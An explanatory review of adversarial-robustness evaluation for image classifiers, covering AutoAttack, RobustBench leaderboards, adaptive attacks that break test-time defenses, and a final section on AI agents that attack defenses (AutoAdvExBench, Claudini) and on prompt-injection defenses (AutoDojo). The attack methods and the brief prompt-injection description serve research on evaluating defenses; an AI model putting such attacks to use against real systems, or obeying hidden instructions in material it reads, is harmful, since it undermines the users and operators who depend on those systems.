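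Croce and Hein (2019) introduced FAB in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. At each step, the attack approximates the boundary between two classes with a flat surface. It finds the points on that surface nearest to the current image and to the original image, then moves to a weighted average of those two points. Once it has crossed the real boundary, it goes back a tenth of the way toward the original image and repeats the process, so the perturbation shrinks over time. FAB has no step size to set, and rescaling the logits does not affect it.

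Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses only the model's class scores, not its gradients, so flat or misleading gradients cannot stop it. The ℓ∞ version first covers the image with vertical stripes that move each color value up or down by the full budget. It then picks a square at a random position, shifts each color channel inside it to one end of the allowed range, and keeps the change if the correct class's lead over the other classes shrinks. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

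AutoAttack counts an example as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. One reason for not averaging the attacks' results is that a single attack can do very badly on some models. On the model where it did worst, Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss left accuracy 89 percentage points higher than the best of the four attacks did. The largest such gap was 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB, and less than 12 for Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss.

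Attacks that do about equally well may succeed on different images. On one model by Wang and Zhang (2019), targeted DLR reduced accuracy to 33.61% and FAB to 31.19%, while all four attacks together reduced it to 29.35%. On most models, combining the attacks lowered accuracy by well under one percentage point more than the best single attack did.

### What AutoAttack found in 2020

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models (models without random components) from recent defense papers. For all but one model, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8.

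The exception was a model by Chongli Qin and colleagues. Its robust accuracy was 52.84% under AutoAttack, against a reported 52.81%. Qin's team had tested it with up to 180 restarts of a PGD variant at 200 steps each, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

Three of the CIFAR-10 models, all at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, show how differently the four attacks can behave:

| | Mądry and colleagues | Zhang and Xu | Pang and colleagues |
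|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 87.14% | 90.25% | 93.52% |
| Robust accuracy reported by inventors | 47.04% | 68.7% | 31.4% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 44.75% | 71.40% | 89.48% |
| Targeted Auto-PGD, DLR | 44.28% | 37.54% | 0.00% |
| Targeted FAB | 44.75% | 38.99% | 0.00% |
| Square Attack | 53.10% | 66.88% | 35.82% |
| AutoAttack | 44.04% | 36.45% | 0.00% |

Zhang and Xu's adversarial interpolation training, which Jiang and colleagues built on, was more than 20 points ahead of standard adversarial training in the reported figures but more than 7 points behind it under AutoAttack. AutoAttack therefore changed the ranking of the defenses as well as their scores. Several other defenses that had claimed record robustness also ended up below the model of Mądry and colleagues.

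Both models that lost more than 30 points fail the second check in the guidelines, because Square Attack, a black-box attack, did better against them than white-box Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. This is a sign of gradient masking. Mądry and colleagues' model passes the check. The 2019 advice was therefore sound, but following it required a good black-box attack and evaluators willing to act on the result.

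The most robust models all used some form of adversarial training. The best CIFAR-10 model at this perturbation budget, which Carmon and colleagues (2019) trained with additional unlabeled images, had a robust accuracy of 59.53%.

The developers of one MNIST model had proved that its robust accuracy is at least 93.32%. AutoAttack gave an upper bound of 93.96%, so its estimate is at most 0.64 percentage points too high. The developers had trained the model specifically to make such proofs possible, though, so AutoAttack's estimates for other models may be further off.

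Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on randomized defenses, averaging 20 gradients at each step of Auto-PGD. In all nine, accuracy was lower than reported, and in seven it was lower by more than 10 points.

### A minimal test

AutoAttack applies existing attacks at fixed settings to every defense, which the guidelines warn against. Tramèr and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the guidelines, objected that no automated tool can fully evaluate a defense, because for any attack someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. Croce and Hein had tested AutoAttack on four of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues studied. On two of these four, AutoAttack only partly succeeded, while the hand-designed attacks succeeded completely. AutoAttack also cannot be applied directly to defenses that detect and reject adversarial examples.

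Later work supports the objection. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021), a tool that searches for a suitable attack on each defense found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on 10 of 24 models. This does not contradict Croce and Hein, who wrote that AutoAttack was not the ultimate attack and proposed it as the minimal test that every new defense should face.

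## RobustBench and the limits of a fixed test, 2020 to 2026

AutoAttack made it practical to test many defenses in the same way. Later in 2020, Croce, Hein and six colleagues used it to build RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defenses. Anyone can submit a model to RobustBench at any time, whereas the 2017 competition could rank only the defenses that existed at its deadline.

### Lessons from earlier attempts

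Croce and colleagues wanted to avoid the problems of two earlier projects. RobustML was a website that collected defenders' claims and other people's attempts to refute them. Its organizers ran no attacks themselves and relied on volunteers, who tested the claims too rarely. DEEPSEC, a benchmark by Ling and colleagues, ran many attacks on many defenses, but Carlini criticized it for averaging over the attacks, as the 2017 competition had done. He also objected that its perturbations were too large and that its threat models differed from those used in training.

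RobustBench's organizers run AutoAttack on submitted models themselves. Each leaderboard has one fixed budget. CIFAR-10 has ℓ∞ and ℓ2 leaderboards, and ImageNet has an ℓ∞ leaderboard. CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, also has an ℓ∞ leaderboard, with the same budget as CIFAR-10's. Developers must have a public paper and share the trained model. They can get a temporary entry by sending only their own AutoAttack results, but the organizers mark it "unverified" and may remove it if they never receive the model.

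RobustBench ranks models by a "best known" column, which lists the lowest accuracy that any accepted evaluation has found. This number is usually the same as the AutoAttack score next to it or differs by a few hundredths of a point.

The organizers also collected more than 80 of the models in a library, where each can be loaded with two lines of code. Researchers had been testing new attacks mostly on two well-known defenses, one of them the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues. On that model, the best and second-best attacks differ by 0.03 percentage points, or three of the 10,000 test images. Such a small difference is weak evidence that one attack is better in general, and researchers may have tuned their attacks to these two models without noticing.

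### The three exclusions

AutoAttack doesn't work equally well on every kind of model, so the organizers exclude three kinds:

- **Models with zero gradients**, for example because they round their input. Attackers can get around this, but someone has to choose a suitable smooth replacement for each defense.
- **Models that make random choices.** Such a model may give different answers for the same image, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes. Tramèr and colleagues studied a randomized classifier of handwritten digits that got unaltered images wrong 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could beat it by submitting the same image until it made a mistake.
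- **Models that run an optimization on each image before answering.** Computing gradients through that process is very difficult or very expensive.

Croce and colleagues argue that defenses of these kinds often just make attacks harder to run. They chose reliable scores over a complete list of defenses, so the leaderboard leaves whole families unranked, including randomized defenses, which they agree can improve robustness and sometimes come with proofs. They also concede that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard, and they promise to lift them if someone develops a reliable standard test for these models.

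### The warning flag

A model can satisfy all three rules and still cause AutoAttack to overestimate its robustness. To stop attacks that use gradients, Xiao and colleagues (2020) replaced the usual ReLU units with a function that keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs are among the k largest, so the loss jumps up and down. The gradient is nonzero but accurate only in a tiny region around the current image, and PGD's steps go far beyond that region.

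Xiao and colleagues reported 52.4% robust accuracy for one of their models. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, but the black-box Square Attack accounted for more than 10 points of the drop. When the organizers ran Square Attack 30 times from different random starts instead of once, accuracy fell to 7.40%. Tramèr and colleagues attacked another of Xiao's models, which had a claimed accuracy of 50.0%. At each step they estimated the slope of the loss from 20,000 random perturbations around the image, which smoothed out jumps in the loss, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

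Because of this case, the organizers added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the white-box attacks achieved. The warning automates a check from the 2019 guidelines, that a black-box attack shouldn't outperform a white-box one. It doesn't appear if Square Attack fails too.

### The case for adaptive attacks

Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defenses using well-known techniques, but no single attack would have worked on all of them. They concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

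One of the thirteen was a detector that adds random noise to an image and measures how the logits change. Its developers assumed that noise affects adversarial examples more than genuine images, and reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. The detector can catch standard attacks that stop just across the boundary between two classes, where a little noise changes the classifier's answer, and those that make the classifier unusually confident. Tramèr and colleagues had to work out what the detector measured before they could design an attack to evade it. They took a genuine image of another class and altered the attacked image until its logits matched, averaging over the noise. The classifier was wrong every time, and the detector caught none of the attacks.

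Two years later, several researchers who had worked on AutoAttack and RobustBench tested nine defenses of a kind that the leaderboard excludes (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022, *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*). These defenses adjust either the image or the model each time they classify something. The reported accuracy was too high for all nine. The table lists five of them, all on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

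| What the defense does | Reported | Re-measured | Classifier without the defense | Increase in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves a differential equation inside the network (SODEF) | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Changes the image to raise the classifier's confidence in its own answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Changes the image until a second network no longer finds it suspicious | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
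| Cleans the image with a generative model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Changes the image until the classifier treats altered copies of it alike | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |

The second defense could not have worked even in principle, because making a classifier more confident in the answer it already gives doesn't change the answer. The added confidence flattens the loss, which stops attacks that rely on confidence scores. An attack that used only the final label got the same 66.6% with and without the defense.

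Four of the nine defenses made an already robust classifier slightly worse. In three cases the loss was two points or less, so it is safer to conclude that they didn't help than that they did harm. The generative model improved on an undefended classifier, but plain adversarial training does better than its 33.7% without making the classifier 176 times slower.

AutoAttack had contributed to some of the inflated scores. Several teams had run it on the underlying classifier and then passed the resulting images to the full defense. But when AutoAttack fails on an image, it returns the original. The underlying classifiers were robust, so most of the "attacked" images were unaltered. SODEF's accuracy was 60.9% under this method. It was 52.2% when Croce, Gowal and colleagues transferred the strongest perturbation found for each image, whether or not it had fooled the underlying classifier.

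The most effective attack varied by defense, which supports Tramèr and colleagues' argument. RobustBench handles this by keeping the standard test for models it suits and accepting anyone's adaptive results in the "best known" column.

Others have tried to improve the standard test instead. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, introduced AutoAE, a program that builds a set of attacks by repeatedly adding whichever one fools the most additional images per step of computation. On 45 leading RobustBench models, its ensembles did at least as well as AutoAttack and another automated method in all but one case, and on 29 models they found a lower accuracy than anyone had before. In April 2026, none of the notes on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards credited a result to AutoAE. Like RobustML, the "best known" column still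 depends partly on people submitting results, though AutoAttack now provides a baseline when nobody does.

### Progress on the leaderboard

The CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ℓ∞ attacks has the most entries. These are some of its leading models over time, as RobustBench listed them on 2 April 2026. In the network names, the first number is the number of layers and the second is a multiplier for their width.

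| Published | Network | Additional training images | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | Unlabeled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| October 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| March 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | Photographs | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

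The 2024 model was still first in April 2026, and the leaderboard had no entries from 2025 or 2026. That could mean nobody has done better or that fewer people are submitting models. An attacker who stays within the budget can make even the leading model misclassify at least 26% of the test images.

Most of the improvement since 2020 appears to come from more data and larger networks. The October 2020 team also trained a network of the same size as its entry without additional photographs, and it reached 57.14%, almost 9 points less. The March 2021 team trained several networks with the same million synthetic images. Robust accuracy was 56.66% for an 18-layer network, 60.73% for a WideResNet-28-10 and 64.20% for a WideResNet-70-16. Going from 70 to 106 layers added only 0.38 points.

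Better training methods alone have contributed less. Among models trained without extra photographs or synthetic images, the best scores 58.09%, less than a point above the 2020 figure, though its network is smaller. Mądry and colleagues' 2018 model scores 44.04%. The leading entries are still based on adversarial training, and better methods may matter more than these figures suggest if networks need them to benefit from so much data.

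Robustness also lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 RobustBench models with ordinary classifiers. On the leaderboard above, the robust models' clean accuracy was on average 12.0 points below that of the best ordinary classifier. The gap was 17.9 points on ImageNet and 29.5 on CIFAR-100. The best ordinary classifiers use better architectures, which explains part of this gap. Against ordinary networks of the same or similar design, the average gaps were 7.6, 8.5 and 17.5 points respectively.

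The best models lose less clean accuracy. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65%, while Bunzel puts a similar ordinary network at about 95.3%. But that network wasn't trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images, so the comparison probably understates the loss.

### Models that passed AutoAttack and then fell

By AutoAttack score alone, the most robust model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard is MeanSparse, from June 2024. It is the 73.71% model with an added operator that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. The operator raised the AutoAttack score to 75.28%. An adaptive attack that replaced the operator with a smoother function when computing gradients lowered the score to 73.10%, slightly below the original model's score.

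The same thing happened twice more:

| Model that MeanSparse was added to | Before | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In each case AutoAttack showed an improvement of one or two points where there was probably none. These errors are small compared with the collapses of 2018, but they are as large as the differences between leading entries, so they can change which entry ranks first. RobustBench ranks MeanSparse second on both datasets because it uses the adaptive results, while Bunzel, who used AutoAttack scores, calls MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model.

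SODEF is an earlier example. A version built on the 66.56% model from March 2021 scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, which would still put it among the top five. Perturbations transferred from the original model reduced its score to 64.20%, and it now ranks sixteenth. SODEF is also a borderline case for the exclusions because it solves an equation for each image, which Croce, Gowal and colleagues count as a kind of optimization.

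Even a correct score covers only the chosen threat model, and Croce and colleagues warn that a good result doesn't guarantee safety in real use. In 2021 they were considering leaderboards for other attacks, such as stickers in a scene or changes to a few pixels. When Bunzel collected the models in 2026, there were still only the four ℓp leaderboards from 2021, and three of them use photographs of 32 by 32 pixels.

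### Can AI agents replace the human attacker?

Adaptive attacks will always be scarcer than new defenses if they need a skilled person. Tramèr and Carlini ruled out automating them in 2020, but later helped build *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether AI agents can do the work. The agents, which are based on language models, receive the code of published defenses and must produce adversarial examples. A combination of the strongest agents broke 37% of the real defenses and 87% of a second set, which Google researchers had rewritten in simple code as exercises for students.

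To find real defenses, the researchers narrowed 612,495 papers down to 211 suitable ones with public code. They got the code from only 46 of these to run, which yielded 51 implementations. An agent receives 1,000 images and must return altered versions within the budget. The agent breaks a defense if the model's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on clean images. Even a perfect attacker would fail against a truly robust model, so a score of 100% may not be achievable.

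An earlier version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from March 2025, shows where the agents got stuck. The best one at the time, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 defenses into a form it could attack and obtained gradients for 22. A single gradient step worked on 13, and the full attack broke 11. When the remaining obstacle was gradient masking, the agent never got around it, though doing so is the central skill in an adaptive attack. Other failures had nothing to do with robustness. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have.

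The best single agent's success rate rose from 21% in that version to 30% in the final one a few months later, with Claude Opus 4. No results on this benchmark appear to have been published for models from 2026, and the 2025 figures probably understate what agents can do now. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents working without human help designed algorithms for attacking language models, and these outperformed more than 30 existing attack algorithms.

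Fixed tests have the same weakness for language models. *AutoDojo* (2026) examines ten defenses against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page. Many defenses that did well against a fixed set of attacks did much worse when the attacks adapted to them. Some still gave real protection, especially those that restrict what the whole system can do instead of relying on a filter or instructions to the model.
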